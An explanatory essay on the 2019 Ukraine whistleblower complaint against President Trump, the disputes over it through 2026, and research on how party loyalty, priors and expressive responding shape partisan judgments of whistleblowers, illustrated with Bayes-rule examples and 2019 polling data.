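# How party loyalty shapes judgments of whistleblowers, from the 2019 Ukraine complaint to AI safety disclosures

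## The 2019 Ukraine complaint and the terms needed to discuss it

A whistleblower is a member or former member of an organisation who reports wrongdoing or danger there to someone who could act on it, such as a regulator, a legislature, an internal watchdog or a newspaper. When the accused is a politician, American Republicans and Democrats often disagree about whether the whistleblower deserves thanks or suspicion. It is hard to tell how much of that disagreement comes from party loyalty and how much from the evidence. The question now also arises about employees of companies that build advanced artificial intelligence, some of whom have publicly warned about their employers.

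In August 2019, an employee of the US intelligence agencies filed a complaint about Republican President Donald Trump's dealings with Ukraine. It is the best-known recent American whistleblower case. The complaint led to Trump's first impeachment, and officials were still fighting over it in 2026.

### From the call to the acquittal

On 25 July 2019, Trump spoke by phone for half an hour with Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's new president. Russian-backed forces occupied part of Ukraine, and the country depended on American military aid, which Trump's administration had just put on hold.

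On 12 August the complainant, whose name the government has never officially released, submitted a complaint to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, an internal watchdog. The law gave Atkinson 14 days to decide whether the complaint "appears credible". On 26 August the Intelligence Community Inspector General (2019) wrote to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, that it did. Atkinson also classed it as an "urgent concern", a legal category that obliges the director to send a complaint to the congressional intelligence committees within seven days.

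Maguire did not send it. His office consulted lawyers at the White House and the Justice Department. On 3 September the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, issued *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019). It reasoned that the president does not belong to the intelligence community and that a diplomatic call is not an intelligence activity, so the seven-day duty did not apply. Maguire also worried that executive privilege (a president's claim to keep certain communications from Congress) might cover the call.

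Atkinson disagreed with Maguire about the duty. On 9 September he told the leaders of the House Intelligence Committee, Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Devin Nunes (Republican), that a complaint existed (Intelligence Community Inspector General, 2019). He set out the disagreement in a second letter, Lawfare reported. Schiff released both letters on 19 September, according to PBS (2019). By then, *The Washington Post* had reported that the complaint concerned a "promise" to a foreign leader.

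On 24 September Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, announced an impeachment inquiry, and Trump declassified the record of the call, which the White House published on 25 September. Schiff's committee received the complaint that evening and published it the next morning, just before Maguire testified. The Democratic-majority House impeached Trump on 18 December 2019, and the Republican-majority Senate acquitted him on 5 February 2020.

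In April 2020 Trump fired Atkinson. Six years later Tulsi Gabbard, by then director of national intelligence, declassified papers from Atkinson's inquiry and accused Atkinson and the complainant of political motives. Her office also asked the Justice Department for a criminal investigation, as Cohen, Perez and Lyngaas reported in *DNI Tulsi Gabbard sends criminal referral over Trump's 2019 impeachment*. Democrats objected at once, and Senator Warner's office described the referral as apparent retaliation in *Warner Statement on Gabbard's Criminal Referral of Lawful Whistleblower* (2026). On 18 November 2026 it was still unclear whether the Justice Department would act on the referral, according to Crosscheck's *Do Declassified Memos Challenge Key 2019 Impeachment Testimony?* (2026).

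### What the complainant alleged, and what other evidence bore out

The central allegation was that Trump had used the call to solicit foreign interference in the 2020 election. According to the complainant, Trump pressed Zelensky to do three things:

- investigate Joe Biden, then a leading Democratic candidate for president, and Biden's son Hunter, who had sat on the board of a Ukrainian energy company;
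- help to show that the allegations of Russian interference in the 2016 election had started in Ukraine, and find and hand over computer servers belonging to the Democratic National Committee;
- speak with Rudy Giuliani, Trump's personal lawyer, and William Barr, the attorney general.

The complainant also wrote that Giuliani had spent months before the call seeking such investigations through Ukrainian officials, and that Ukraine's leaders had come to believe a meeting or call with Trump depended on their willingness to go along. After the call, according to the complaint, White House staff moved the transcript into a computer system meant for highly sensitive intelligence. A classified appendix described the suspension of military aid, though the complainant did not claim to know that it was connected to these events.

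Very little of the complaint was first-hand. The complainant acknowledged not having listened to the call and relied on several White House officials who had direct knowledge of it. More than half a dozen officials had supplied facts over four months, and much of the account of Giuliani came from press reports and interviews. On the form that accompanied the complaint, the complainant ticked two boxes, one for personal or direct knowledge of "events or records involved" and one for information from other employees. Atkinson's office said it had found that the complainant had direct knowledge of "certain alleged conduct" but did not say publicly which conduct.

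Readers could soon check the complaint's account of the call against the White House's *Memorandum of Telephone Conversation between President Trump and President Zelenskyy* (2019), which staff compiled from notes and recollections and is not a verbatim transcript. The memorandum confirms most of the central allegation. After Zelensky mentioned buying more Javelin anti-tank missiles, Trump replied, "I would like you to do us a favor though", and brought up a server and CrowdStrike, the American security firm that had examined the Democrats' servers. Later, Trump raised the claim that Biden had stopped a prosecution and told Zelensky that "whatever you can do with the Attorney General would be great". He said several times that Giuliani and Barr would call.

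The complaint does not match the record of the call exactly. The complainant reported that Trump asked Zelensky to hand over servers. In the record, Trump says that people believe Ukraine has the server and asks Zelensky to "get to the bottom of it", but does not ask him to hand anything over. The complainant also reported that Trump praised Yuriy Lutsenko, the serving prosecutor general, and suggested keeping him in the job. The prosecutor Trump praises in the record is not named and had been "shut down", which sounds more like Lutsenko's dismissed predecessor, and Trump does not suggest keeping anyone. These look like the errors that arise when a story passes through several people.

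"Pressure" is harder to check because it depends on how one interprets the call. Trump made no explicit threat and did not mention the suspended aid. Time reported that Zelensky, sitting beside Trump at the United Nations in September 2019, said the call had not felt like pressure. His statement is weak evidence either way, since he still needed Trump's help.

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, judged that congressional depositions and independent reporting "largely supported the factual allegations" about the wider story. Gordon Sondland, the American ambassador to the European Union, testified in November 2019 that a White House meeting for Zelensky had depended on Ukraine announcing the investigations. *Overwhelming Confirmation of Whistleblower Complaint*, published by the legal site Just Security, marked the statements in the complaint that later evidence had corroborated,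 and cautioned that the unmarked ones should not be taken as refuted.

### The grounds for doubt

Republicans first objected that the complaint relied on other people's accounts. On 30 September McCarthy, Nunes and Jordan (2019), three leading House Republicans, wrote to Atkinson that every allegation rested on press reports, speculation or second-hand knowledge. They could also cite the guidance that Atkinson's office gave the complainant, which said the inspector general needed "reliable, first-hand information" to find an urgent concern credible.

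Atkinson's office replied the same day in the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Statement on Processing of Whistleblower Complaints* (2019). It argued that the statute contains no such requirement and that an office cannot add conditions to a law. It also said it had turned away no complaint on this ground since Atkinson took over in May 2018. The conservative Heritage Foundation answered in *What's Going On in the Intelligence Community IG Office?* that the guidance had never stopped anyone from filing and had restricted only Atkinson's own finding of credibility. Heritage is right about the wording of the guidance, but Atkinson has the stronger legal argument, because the statute's only test is whether a complaint "appears credible" after a two-week review.

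That review was limited, however. Atkinson chose not to request the record of the call because he expected negotiations over access to take longer than the 14 days. According to ODNI's press release *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), four people were interviewed, including the complainant, and none had first-hand knowledge of the call. One of them, a source for the complaint, said after reading the call record that they could not have got from "point A to Z" as the complainant had. ODNI chose these passages while arguing for a prosecution, so they are best read as the strongest ones critics could select.

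The complainant's contact with Congress did more damage. The Associated Press' *Whistleblower spoke to Schiff aides before filing complaint* reported that the complainant had approached staff of Schiff's committee before filing, which gave Democrats early warning of the accusations. A spokesman for Schiff described this as the kind of request for guidance that committees receive under both parties. Schiff had already said publicly that the committee had not spoken directly with the whistleblower, which PolitiFact rated false. Trump said that Schiff "probably helped write" the complaint (Fortune, 2019), but PolitiFact found no evidence for that.

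The 2026 papers contain new information about the complainant's candour. When investigators asked who else knew about the disclosure, the complainant did not mention the committee staff, and corrected this by telephone only in October, after the press had reported the contact. ODNI calls this a lie. Its summary supports only the claim that the complainant omitted the contact when asked directly, but that is still serious in someone whose account rested on trust.

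Critics accurately quoted Atkinson, who wrote on the fifth page of his 26 August letter that the review had "identified some indicia of an arguable political bias" on the complainant's part "in favor of a rival political candidate". In the same sentence, he wrote that this evidence "did not change my determination", particularly given the other information his office had obtained. Tom Cotton, a Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, complained in a letter that Atkinson had refused to explain the remark to senators (Senator Cotton's office, 2019). Press reports first traced the remark to the complainant's registration as a Democrat. Later, the Washington Examiner's *Whistleblower had 'professional' tie to 2020 Democratic candidate* reported a working connection as well. According to ODNI, the complainant told investigators about working closely with Biden and travelling to Ukraine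 with him.

A whistleblower's motive matters most when listeners have only that person's word. The public was in roughly that position until 25 September 2019. After that, anyone could read what Trump had said to Zelensky, so the complainant's voter registration had little bearing on that part of the complaint. Doubts about the complainant's motive matter more for the parts that rest on unnamed officials, and for the decision to treat the request as an abuse of power.

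Maguire's testimony on 26 September is often quoted in the complainant's defence. Schiff asked him whether he thought the complainant was a "political hack", Trump's phrase. A few questions later, according to the hearing transcript, the House Intelligence Committee's *Whistleblower Disclosure* (2019), Maguire replied, "I think the whistleblower did the right thing." He added that the complainant had followed the law at every step. This carried weight because Maguire had withheld the complaint, but he was judging only the complainant's conduct. He confirmed to Nunes that he had not investigated whether the allegations were true, and he had already told Schiff that he did not know who the complainant was.

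### In-party, out-party and congenial disclosures

Schiff and Nunes had the same documents at that hearing. Schiff praised "the courage of a single person", while Nunes congratulated the Democrats on their "latest information warfare operation against the President".

A person's *in-party* is the party they identify with, and the *out-party* is the opposing one. Schiff's out-party is the Republican Party, and Nunes's is the Democratic Party. A disclosure is *congenial* to a person if it hurts their out-party and *uncongenial* if it hurts their in-party. The Ukraine complaint accused a Republican president of seeking help against a Democratic rival, so it was congenial to Democrats and uncongenial to Republicans. Neither term implies that the disclosure is true or false. A Democrat who read the call record and concluded that Trump had asked for an investigation of Biden held a congenial belief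 that was also well founded.

The word *whistleblower* should be used just as neutrally. In the ODNI release, it appears in quotation marks after "so-called", as if bias or second-hand knowledge disqualified a person. The definition at the start of this section depends only on membership, the content of the report and who received it, so the 2019 complainant qualifies even if every criticism above is correct. Whoever complained to the current inspector general that Gabbard's side had restricted a classified report "for political purposes" also qualifies. Gabbard denies that allegation.

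### A partisan gap and a reversal

A *partisan gap* is the difference in how the two parties' supporters answer one question at one time. If 80% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans approve of a whistleblower, the gap is 50 points. Polls in autumn 2019 found a wide gap, but that doesn't prove partisan motivated reasoning, which is weighing evidence to reach the conclusion that suits one's party. Democrats might trust whistleblowers more, whoever is accused.

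A *reversal* is a change in which party's supporters back whistleblowers, or a kind of disclosure, when the accused party changes. Seeing one takes at least two disclosures, one against each party. Suppose that party loyalty adds *c* points to support for a congenial disclosure and takes *c* points off support for an uncongenial one. Suppose also that, loyalty aside, Democrats back whistleblowers *b* points more than Republicans do. The gap, counted as Democrats minus Republicans, is then *b* + 2*c* when a Republican stands accused and *b* − 2*c* when a Democrat does. A single poll gives only the first sum, and many pairs of *b* and *c* produce it. In these invented figures, all three worlds look identical until a Democrat is accused:

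| | Republican accused (Dem. / Rep.) | Democrat accused (Dem. / Rep.) | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady difference | 80% / 30% | 80% / 30% | 50 | 0 |
| Loyalty without reversal | 80% / 30% | 60% / 50% | 30 | 10 |
| Reversal | 80% / 30% | 35% / 75% | 5 | 22.5 |

In the middle row, loyalty moves each party's supporters by 20 points between the two cases, yet Democrats approve more than Republicans in both. A reversal appears only when 2*c* is larger than the standing difference *b*, so the lack of a reversal does not show that loyalty has no effect.

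The arithmetic also assumes that the two disclosures differ only in the party accused, but real disclosures usually differ in other ways too. In the Ukraine case, the White House published the decisive document 44 days after the complaint. If supporters of both parties are less favorable towards a later whistleblower who has no such document, the reason may be the weaker evidence.

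## Why supporters of different parties can read the same disclosure differently

Political scientists disagree about how party loyalty changes people's answers, and the quantity *c* in that arithmetic measures only the size of the change. A Trump supporter who told a pollster in October 2019 that the Ukraine complainant had done wrong could have given that answer for any of four quite different reasons.

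Someone who dismissed the Ukraine complaint may have wanted Trump to be innocent, and so focused on its second-hand sources and skimmed the call record. This is partisan motivated reasoning. If it explains the dismissal, the same person would not have minded second-hand sources in a complaint about a Democrat.

Or perhaps the person never studied the complaint and took a *party cue*, a signal from a party or its leaders about which side their supporters should take. Trump and the House Republicans gave many such cues. In that case, opinion should follow what leaders say, with a small partisan gap before they speak and a wider one afterwards.

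A third possibility is that the person weighed the evidence fairly but started with different expectations. Someone who had heard for two years that Trump had conspired with Russia, and then saw the special counsel's investigation fail to establish it, had some reason to expect the next accusation to be weak too. Statisticians call a belief held before new evidence arrives a *prior*. If different priors explain the gap, it should narrow as evidence that both sides accept accumulates.

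Finally, people may give a pollster the answer that supports their side, whatever they believe, which is called *expressive responding*. A partisan gap produced this way should shrink when people have something to gain by answering sincerely.

Any of the four possible causes, if strong enough, would also reverse the partisan split when the accused is a Democrat. So even two well-matched polls, one about an accused Republican and one about an accused Democrat, would not be enough to identify the cause.

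### Motivated reasoning, from Kunda to Taber and Lodge

Psychologists were arguing about wishful thinking long before anyone applied the idea to party loyalty. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave it the form that most later writers use. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the methods they think most appropriate for finding it, while people with a directional goal want a particular answer and use the methods most likely to produce it.

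Kunda argued that people with directional goals try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. They search memory for facts and rules that support the conclusion they want, without noticing that the search is one-sided, and they give up the conclusion if they can't build a respectable case. On this view, Trump's supporters could build a decent case against the Ukraine complaint from its second-hand sources, the complainant's voter registration and the complainant's early contact with Schiff's staff. The call record, released on 25 September 2019, took away some of that material. It was then hard to argue credibly that Trump had never raised Biden, but much easier to argue that raising Biden was harmless.

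Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, tested the idea in politics with two laboratory experiments on students at Stony Brook University, 126 in one and 136 in the other. The students first gave their views on gun control or affirmative action. Each then saw a computer screen with 16 hidden arguments, labelled only by source, such as the National Rifle Association or the Democratic Party, and could open eight. In a later task on the other issue, they rated the strength of four arguments for and four against. The researchers repeatedly told the students to be fair and said they would have to explain the issue to other students.

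Many students in Taber and Lodge's experiments showed bias even though they had been told to be fair. When they could choose what to read, the third who knew most about politics picked their own side's arguments 70 to 75% of the time. Students with strong views or a lot of political knowledge also rated arguments they agreed with as stronger, and spent 25 to 50% longer on those they disagreed with. In the second experiment, students wrote down their thoughts, and their thoughts about arguments they disagreed with were mostly objections. After reading a balanced set of arguments, the best-informed third held views on affirmative action about 27% more extreme than before. The least informed showed little or no bias in their ratings.

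These samples are small, since a third of one experiment's students on one issue is about 20 people. Across the two experiments, Democrats outnumbered Republicans by more than two to one. Taber and Lodge also measured attachment to an opinion, which is not quite the same as loyalty to a party. Later findings have sometimes differed from theirs. *Bayesian or biased?* compared people's revised political beliefs with those an unbiased reasoner would have reached, and found that better analytic thinkers came closer to the unbiased beliefs. Analytic skill and political knowledge differ, so both results could be right. *The Fairest Test*, by a researcher who had expected Taber and Lodge's theory to hold up, describes study after study in which people's beliefs moved with the evidence, often even among sceptics.

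Taber and Lodge noted that what their article calls "bias" could also be read as "skepticism". Someone who has thought hard about gun control may reasonably trust that thinking over a lobby group's pamphlet. They answered that a person who bends every new fact to fit an old opinion can no longer learn from the world. That is fair, but it leaves open how an observer can tell skepticism from bias.

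### A worked example with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule sets out how far a piece of evidence ought to move a belief. It is easiest to use with odds. Someone who is 80% sure of wrongdoing puts the odds at 4 to 1. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how much likelier such evidence is if the accused is guilty than if the accused is innocent. Then

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

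Suppose an official files a complaint against a politician. An opponent of the politician starts out 80% sure of wrongdoing and a supporter 30% sure. The figures are invented, but the sums are exact:

| | Belief before | Odds before | Likelihood ratio | Odds after | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | 80% | 4 to 1 | 4 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| Supporter who rates the complaint the same | 30% | 3 to 7 | 4 | 12 to 7 | 63% |
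| Supporter who gives it little weight | 30% | 3 to 7 | 1.2 | 3.6 to 7 | 34% |

In the first two rows, both people treat the complaint as four times as likely if the accused is guilty as if they are innocent. After reading it, their disagreement shrinks from 50 points to 31. A pollster would still report a partisan gap, but both gave the complaint the same weight, and neither needs to be biased for the gap to remain.

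If the supporter uses the ratio of 1.2, the gap grows to 60 points. Different starting points alone can't explain that. The supporter must think the complaint is weaker evidence than the opponent does, because of either bias or distrust of the source.

Unbiased people can read the same disclosure differently if they differ in how much they trust the whistleblower. Suppose an honest official would file such a complaint 80% of the time if the politician were guilty and 20% of the time if not, which makes the complaint four times as likely if the politician is guilty. A partisan official would file it regardless. For someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that this official is a partisan, the ratio falls from 4 to (0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75) ÷ (0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75), or about 1.2. In 2019, 75% was a high estimate, given that Atkinson had looked into the complainant's politics and still found the complaint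 credible. But the complainant's voter registration, past work with Biden and failure to mention contact with Schiff's staff were reasons for some distrust.

The same calculation explains why opponents and supporters can disagree about whether a whistleblower is believable, a common poll question, even if they start with equal trust and reason the same way. Suppose both initially think there is a 50% chance that the whistleblower is honest. After the complaint, the opponent should lower that estimate to about 40% and the supporter to about 28%, because an accusation that looks unlikely is a reason to doubt the person who makes it.

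### What a gap cannot prove

Critics of the research on motivated reasoning base their case on the difficulty of telling why someone rejected a piece of evidence. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, call this the "observational equivalence problem". They imagine a climate sceptic who reads a scientific report and an article calling climate change a hoax, then rejects the report and believes the article. This person may have discounted the report because it contradicts what they want to believe. Or they may want only the truth, but distrust scientists and trust the newspaper. The resulting belief is the same in both cases, and a survey answer seldom reveals whether the conclusion itself determined how much weight the person gave the evidence.

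Druckman and McGrath conclude that researchers have little clear evidence on how common motivated reasoning is. This matters because people who want the truth but distrust a source will respond to better sources, whereas people who want a particular answer will find fault with those too. In the Ukraine case, Trump's own White House published the call record, so his supporters had little reason to think his enemies had forged it.

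Randomised experiments can have this problem too. In *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) criticise two widely used designs. In one, people read about the same study with either a welcome or an unwelcome finding. In the other, people read the same text with one party's endorsement or the other's. Both designs change what people want to believe, but also what they have good reason to expect. Switching the party of an accused politician carries the same risk, since many people sincerely think the other party's politicians are more likely to cheat.

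Ditto (2019) defended a pooled analysis of experiments on partisan bias by replying that the team had chosen the studies least open to this kind of explanation, and that most scientists and laypeople think such studies demonstrate bias. The careful selection helps the defense, but the appeal to common opinion helps less, because the critics argue that this opinion is mistaken.

A few researchers have instead built tests in which they can calculate the honest response. *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?* (Little and Nunnari, 2025) describes one, Michael Thaler's 2024 experiment. Participants first guess a number, choosing it so that they think the truth is equally likely to be higher or lower. They then get a message that the truth is, say, higher, and judge whether the message is reliable. Since they thought both directions equally likely, the direction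 is no evidence of whether the message is reliable. Even so, participants tended to trust messages that moved their beliefs the way they wanted. This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but as Little and Nunnari point out, real political news rarely comes in this form, and a whistleblower's complaint certainly doesn't.

### An energy law and a request for accuracy

If goals distort judgment, changing people's goals should change their judgments. Toby Bolsen, James Druckman and Fay Lomax Cook tested this in an experiment using the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007. Druckman and McGrath later called it one of the few experiments to manipulate goals directly.

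All the participants discussed here read factual information about the law. The researchers randomly varied the party endorsement and the goal participants were given. Some people learned that Democrats backed the law, some that Republicans did, and some saw no endorsement. Separately, some read that they would have to justify their party affiliation, which should make them think as partisans. Others read that they would have to justify their position on the law, which should make them want a position they could defend. The rest got no such prompt.

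Without the accuracy prompt, people supported the law when their own party endorsed it and opposed the same law when the other party did. The endorsements had no detectable effect on people the researchers had asked to justify their position. Democrats in this group held similar views whichever party's endorsement they saw, and those views were in line with the factual information.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people treat an endorsement purely as useful information, because a person trying to be accurate would still use useful information. It fits motivated reasoning, but it fits about equally well with a simpler explanation, that people rely on party cues to save effort and drop them when asked to think. Leeper and Slothuus (2014) noted that scholars agree little on how parties influence opinion, and results like this one, which fit more than one explanation, show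 why.

Druckman and McGrath also point out that the participants dealt with one piece of information, under explicit instructions that nobody gets while reading the news. They add that telling people to justify their party affiliation may have encouraged them to side with their party, whatever they thought of the law. Merola goes further in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, arguing that no experiment has yet manipulated partisan motives cleanly.

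### Learning the party before or after the reasons

Little and Nunnari found a test that uses the order in which people learn things and does not require knowing how much weight they ought to give the evidence.

The order in which evidence arrives should not affect the final belief of someone who updates honestly. Suppose the supporter who starts at 30% receives two pieces of evidence, a damaging one with a ratio of 4 and one favouring the accused with a ratio of 0.5. If the damaging evidence comes first, the supporter's belief rises to 63% and then falls to 46%. If the favourable evidence comes first, it falls to 18% and then rises to 46%. The result is the same because the ratios are multiplied, and multiplication gives the same product in any order. Little and Nunnari show that this holds even when one fact changes the meaning of another. A person who reads a complaint and only later learns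 that its author worked for the accused's rival can go back and discount it, reaching the same belief as if they had known from the start.

If party loyalty distorts how people take in evidence, it should have more effect when they know which party a complaint hurts before they read it. They may skim or forget the parts that damage their own party. Those who find out only afterward can't filter the complaint as they read, and they are unlikely to unlearn what they took in.

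Little and Nunnari recruited 1,500 American Democrats and Republicans online, in roughly equal numbers, and showed each of them six real state ballot propositions. One was Colorado's Proposition 131 of 2024, which would have brought ranked-choice voting to several state offices. Participants estimated their chance of voting for each proposition. They then saw, in random order, a short reason for or against it and a list of two supporters from one party and two opponents from the other. Because every proposition had real supporters and opponents in both parties, the researchers could choose which party appeared to be in favour without lying. Participants then gave a second estimate.

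Participants' support was about 12 points higher when they saw their own party in favour than when they saw the other party in favour. That difference was more than twice the effect of reading a reason in favour instead of one against. They also rated reasons as better when they fitted what they already believed. Many earlier researchers would have taken both results as signs of motivated reasoning.

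Seeing the endorsement first did not increase its effect, though. The effect was 0.8 points smaller in that case, a difference indistinguishable from zero, and the researchers could rule out an increase of even one point. Later memory questions did not support the idea that people forget inconvenient reasons either. The participants behaved as if their party's endorsement were information about the proposition, and they read the reasons the same way whether or not they had already seen it.

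Little and Nunnari ran a second study, without political parties, on another 1,500 people. They randomly assigned participants to argue for or against a proposition and offered a bonus for persuasive arguments. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposition, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people arguing in favour ended up about 7 points more supportive than people arguing against. Learning it beforehand widened this gap by another 4.7 points, an increase unlikely to be due to chance. About half of the increase appeared while participants were still reading, which suggests that they gave more weight to information that helped their side.

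Kunda had reported a similar result from older experiments, in which telling people they would have to justify their judgments reduced their biases only if they heard it before seeing the information.

Little and Nunnari suspect that motivated reasoning is more common among people who argue about politics, such as politicians and activists, than among ordinary voters. Schiff and Nunes, who had chosen sides before the hearing, fit that description. The null result of the first study doesn't automatically apply to whistleblowers, though. The researchers needed propositions that weren't already tied to a party, such as one about ranked-choice voting in Colorado, and few people's pride in their party depends on those. An accusation against a president they voted for is more likely to threaten that pride. The test also can't detect a motive that shaped people's beliefs before the experiment began,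 as Little and Nunnari acknowledge.

### Paying for correct answers

All of these experiments rely on what people tell researchers, which isn't always what they believe. Druckman and McGrath list several reasons. Respondents who don't know the answer may pick the one they would prefer. Others may use the question to show which party they support. Those who think polls influence policy may also exaggerate on purpose, which would be understandable during an impeachment.

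Researchers usually test whether partisans believe their own answers by paying for correct ones. In a 2015 study, John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber asked factual questions that Democrats and Republicans tend to answer differently, and offered some respondents small payments for correct answers. The payments cut the partisan gap by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller sum for answering "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. This suggests that much of the apparent disagreement came from people guessing in their party's favor.

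Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later paid respondents for correct answers and let them look things up first. Payment narrowed the gap only a little, less than in the earlier study, and respondents still chose news sources that suited their party. Together, the two studies suggest that how much of the gap is cheering varies a lot with the question and the study design. Payment is also an imperfect test because it makes people think harder, so a gap that closes under payment may have come from laziness as well as insincerity.

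A pollster can pay respondents for a correct answer to "Does the call record show Trump asking Zelensky about Biden?" because the record settles it. "Did the whistleblower do the right thing?" has no correct answer, so research on paid answers can't show how much of a gap in praise or blame is sincere, and applying a figure such as 80% to that gap would be a mistake. But if Democrats and Republicans agree about the record when paid for accuracy and still disagree about the whistleblower, their disagreement is over values or loyalty rather than what happened. Researchers can also pay people to predict other people's opinions, as Little and Nunnari did when they asked what share of a participant's own party would back each proposition. Their order test found no detectable effect on that question either.

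### Telling the four apart

Researchers could adapt the order test to whistleblowers quite easily. They could give people a complaint with the accused's party blacked out, reveal the party afterwards, and compare their verdicts with those of people who knew it from the start. Observations about timing, evidence that both sides accept, and money would help test the other explanations. A party cue can be reasonable evidence, so the second and third rows below overlap in practice, and more than one explanation can hold for the same person.

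| Explanation | What produces the gap | Observation that would set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Partisan motivated reasoning | People weigh evidence so as to reach the conclusion that suits their party | People who know the accused's party before reading the evidence end up further apart than people who learn it afterwards |
| Following party cues | People adopt the position their leaders take | The gap opens when leaders speak, without new evidence, and closes among supporters whose leaders change sides |
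| Honest updating from different priors | People start from different beliefs, or trust the source to different degrees | Order makes no difference, and the gap narrows as evidence arrives that both sides trust |
| Expressive responding | People cheer for their side whatever they believe | The gap shrinks when correct answers earn money, where a question has a correct answer |

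## What polls found about the Ukraine whistleblower

Pollsters began asking about the Ukraine complainant before the complaint was public and were still asking in November 2019. The gap they found between the parties depended heavily on the question. Lee Miringoff, whose Marist Institute for Public Opinion ran several of these polls, advised readers in Marist Poll's *Impeachment, Sep 2019* (2019) to watch the timing and "specific question wording" of each one. The pollsters did not pay for correct answers or vary the order in which people learned things, so their results cannot be used to distinguish motivated reasoning from party cues, different prior beliefs or answers meant to show support for one's party.

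### Patriot, traitor or "don't know"

On 1 and 2 October 2019, a week after the White House published the call record, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 1,006 adults online for USA Today. It asked whether the whistleblower who had reported the call to the inspector general was "a patriot or a traitor". People could also answer "don't know". Ipsos' *Nearly Half of Americans Support Trump Impeachment* (2019) gives the answers by party:

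| Group (number interviewed) | Patriot | Traitor | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats (412) | 71% | 10% | 18% |
| Republicans (403) | 21% | 36% | 43% |
| Independents (115) | 31% | 15% | 54% |
| All adults (1,006) | 44% | 21% | 36% |

The most common Republican answer was "don't know", and one in five Republicans said "patriot". Ipsos put the uncertainty on its Republican figures at plus or minus 5.6 points, so "traitor" might have been as common as "don't know". Even at the top of that range, fewer than half of Republicans called the complainant a traitor. Republicans were more divided than Democrats, most of whom viewed the complainant favourably.

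In the same poll, Republicans were almost as likely as Democrats to say they were familiar with the complaint (62% against 68%). When Ipsos asked whether the House should impeach Trump, 68% of Republicans said it should not and only 15% answered "don't know". Many Republicans had therefore made up their minds about impeachment but not about the person whose complaint had started it. Ipsos did not ask why, but some may have thought the complainant wrong but not treasonous, and others may have been unwilling to judge somebody whose name they didn't know.

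Independents' views are harder to determine. Fewer than half were familiar with the complaint, and because the sample included only 115 independents, their figures could be off by 10 points either way.

The Economist magazine and the polling company YouGov polled 1,500 adult citizens between 28 September and 1 October. They showed people ten words and asked which they would use for the whistleblower and which they would definitely not use. People could leave any word unmarked, and for nine of the ten words, at least half did. The Economist/YouGov (2019) reported that 34% would use "honorable" and 20% definitely would not. The figures for "patriot" were 32% and 18%, for "hero" 23% and 21%, and for "traitor" 19% and 31%. On a separate question, 41% had a favourable opinion of the whistleblower and 31% an unfavourable one.

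YouGov reported that 36% of Republicans would call the complainant a traitor, the same share as in the Ipsos poll. But 44% of all adults chose "patriot" in the Ipsos poll, compared with 32% in YouGov's a few days later. The most likely reason for the gap is that Ipsos offered only two labels, so people who thought the complainant had done an ordinary, proper thing, and liked neither word, could reject "traitor" most clearly by choosing "patriot". If so, the Ipsos figures somewhat overstate how much Democrats and independents admired the complainant.

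YouGov's list also came close to asking about motive by including "partisan" and "unbiased". Nineteen per cent would use "partisan" and 17% "unbiased", while about two-thirds had no opinion on either word, the highest share for any pair on the list. The complainant's motive was already a leading Republican objection, but few people had much to judge it by. Atkinson's remark about possible political bias had only just come out, and the press had not yet reported the complainant's contact with Schiff's staff.

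Most people had not read the complaint either, with 59% telling YouGov that they had read none of it. Some of the 41% who said they had read some or all of it were probably exaggerating. The majority, at least, must have based their opinions of the complainant on news coverage and what politicians said, so party cues could easily influence them.

### Was it appropriate to complain?

YouGov reported that Republicans thought the complaint inappropriate while Democrats and independents thought it appropriate, but it gave no percentages by party. The finding appears to come from a more general question about whether it is appropriate for federal employees in the intelligence community to file complaints against a president's actions. Overall, 51% said it was and 27% said it was not. The question did not mention Ukraine, but it came right after two about the Ukraine complaint, so respondents almost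 certainly had Trump in mind.

The Economist/YouGov (2019) had asked the same question on 22–24 September, before the call record and the complaint came out. In that poll, 51% said such complaints were appropriate and 30% said they were not. In the week between the two polls, the share of people who had heard "a lot" about the whistleblower rose from 29% to 52%, but the answers hardly changed. People seem either to have already held a view about such complaints or to have formed one as soon as they heard who was accused.

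### Whether to name the complainant

Democrats and Republicans disagreed most about anonymity. Marist polled 1,124 adults for NPR and PBS NewsHour from 11 to 15 November 2019, the week of the first public impeachment hearings. Marist Poll's *Impeachment & the 2020 Election, Nov 2019* (2019) reports that 56% of adults said the whistleblower's identity should be protected and 39% said it should be revealed. Michigan Public's *Poll* (November 2019), a radio station's copy of NPR's report, reports that 83% of Democrats would protect the person's identity and 78% of Republicans would reveal it. At most 22% of Republicans can therefore have favoured protection, so the partisan gap was at least 61 points.

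The gap was that wide partly because few people declined to take a side. About 5% of adults gave neither answer, compared with 36% who answered "don't know" when Ipsos offered its two labels. A Republican who would not call the complainant a traitor could still think the public should know who the person was.

Answering the question also meant taking a side in an ongoing political dispute. In early October, House Democrats were already considering how to hide the whistleblower's identity during testimony because they feared Republican colleagues would leak it.

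Both answers are defensible. Supporters of anonymity could argue that the complainant risked reprisals and that the call record made the complainant's word less important. Supporters of disclosure could reply that an accused president should know his accuser, and that the public could not assess the complainant's ties to Democrats without a name. In 2019 the arguments for anonymity helped Democrats and those for disclosure helped Republicans, so a poll taken then cannot show whether people would have made the same argument if it had helped the other party.

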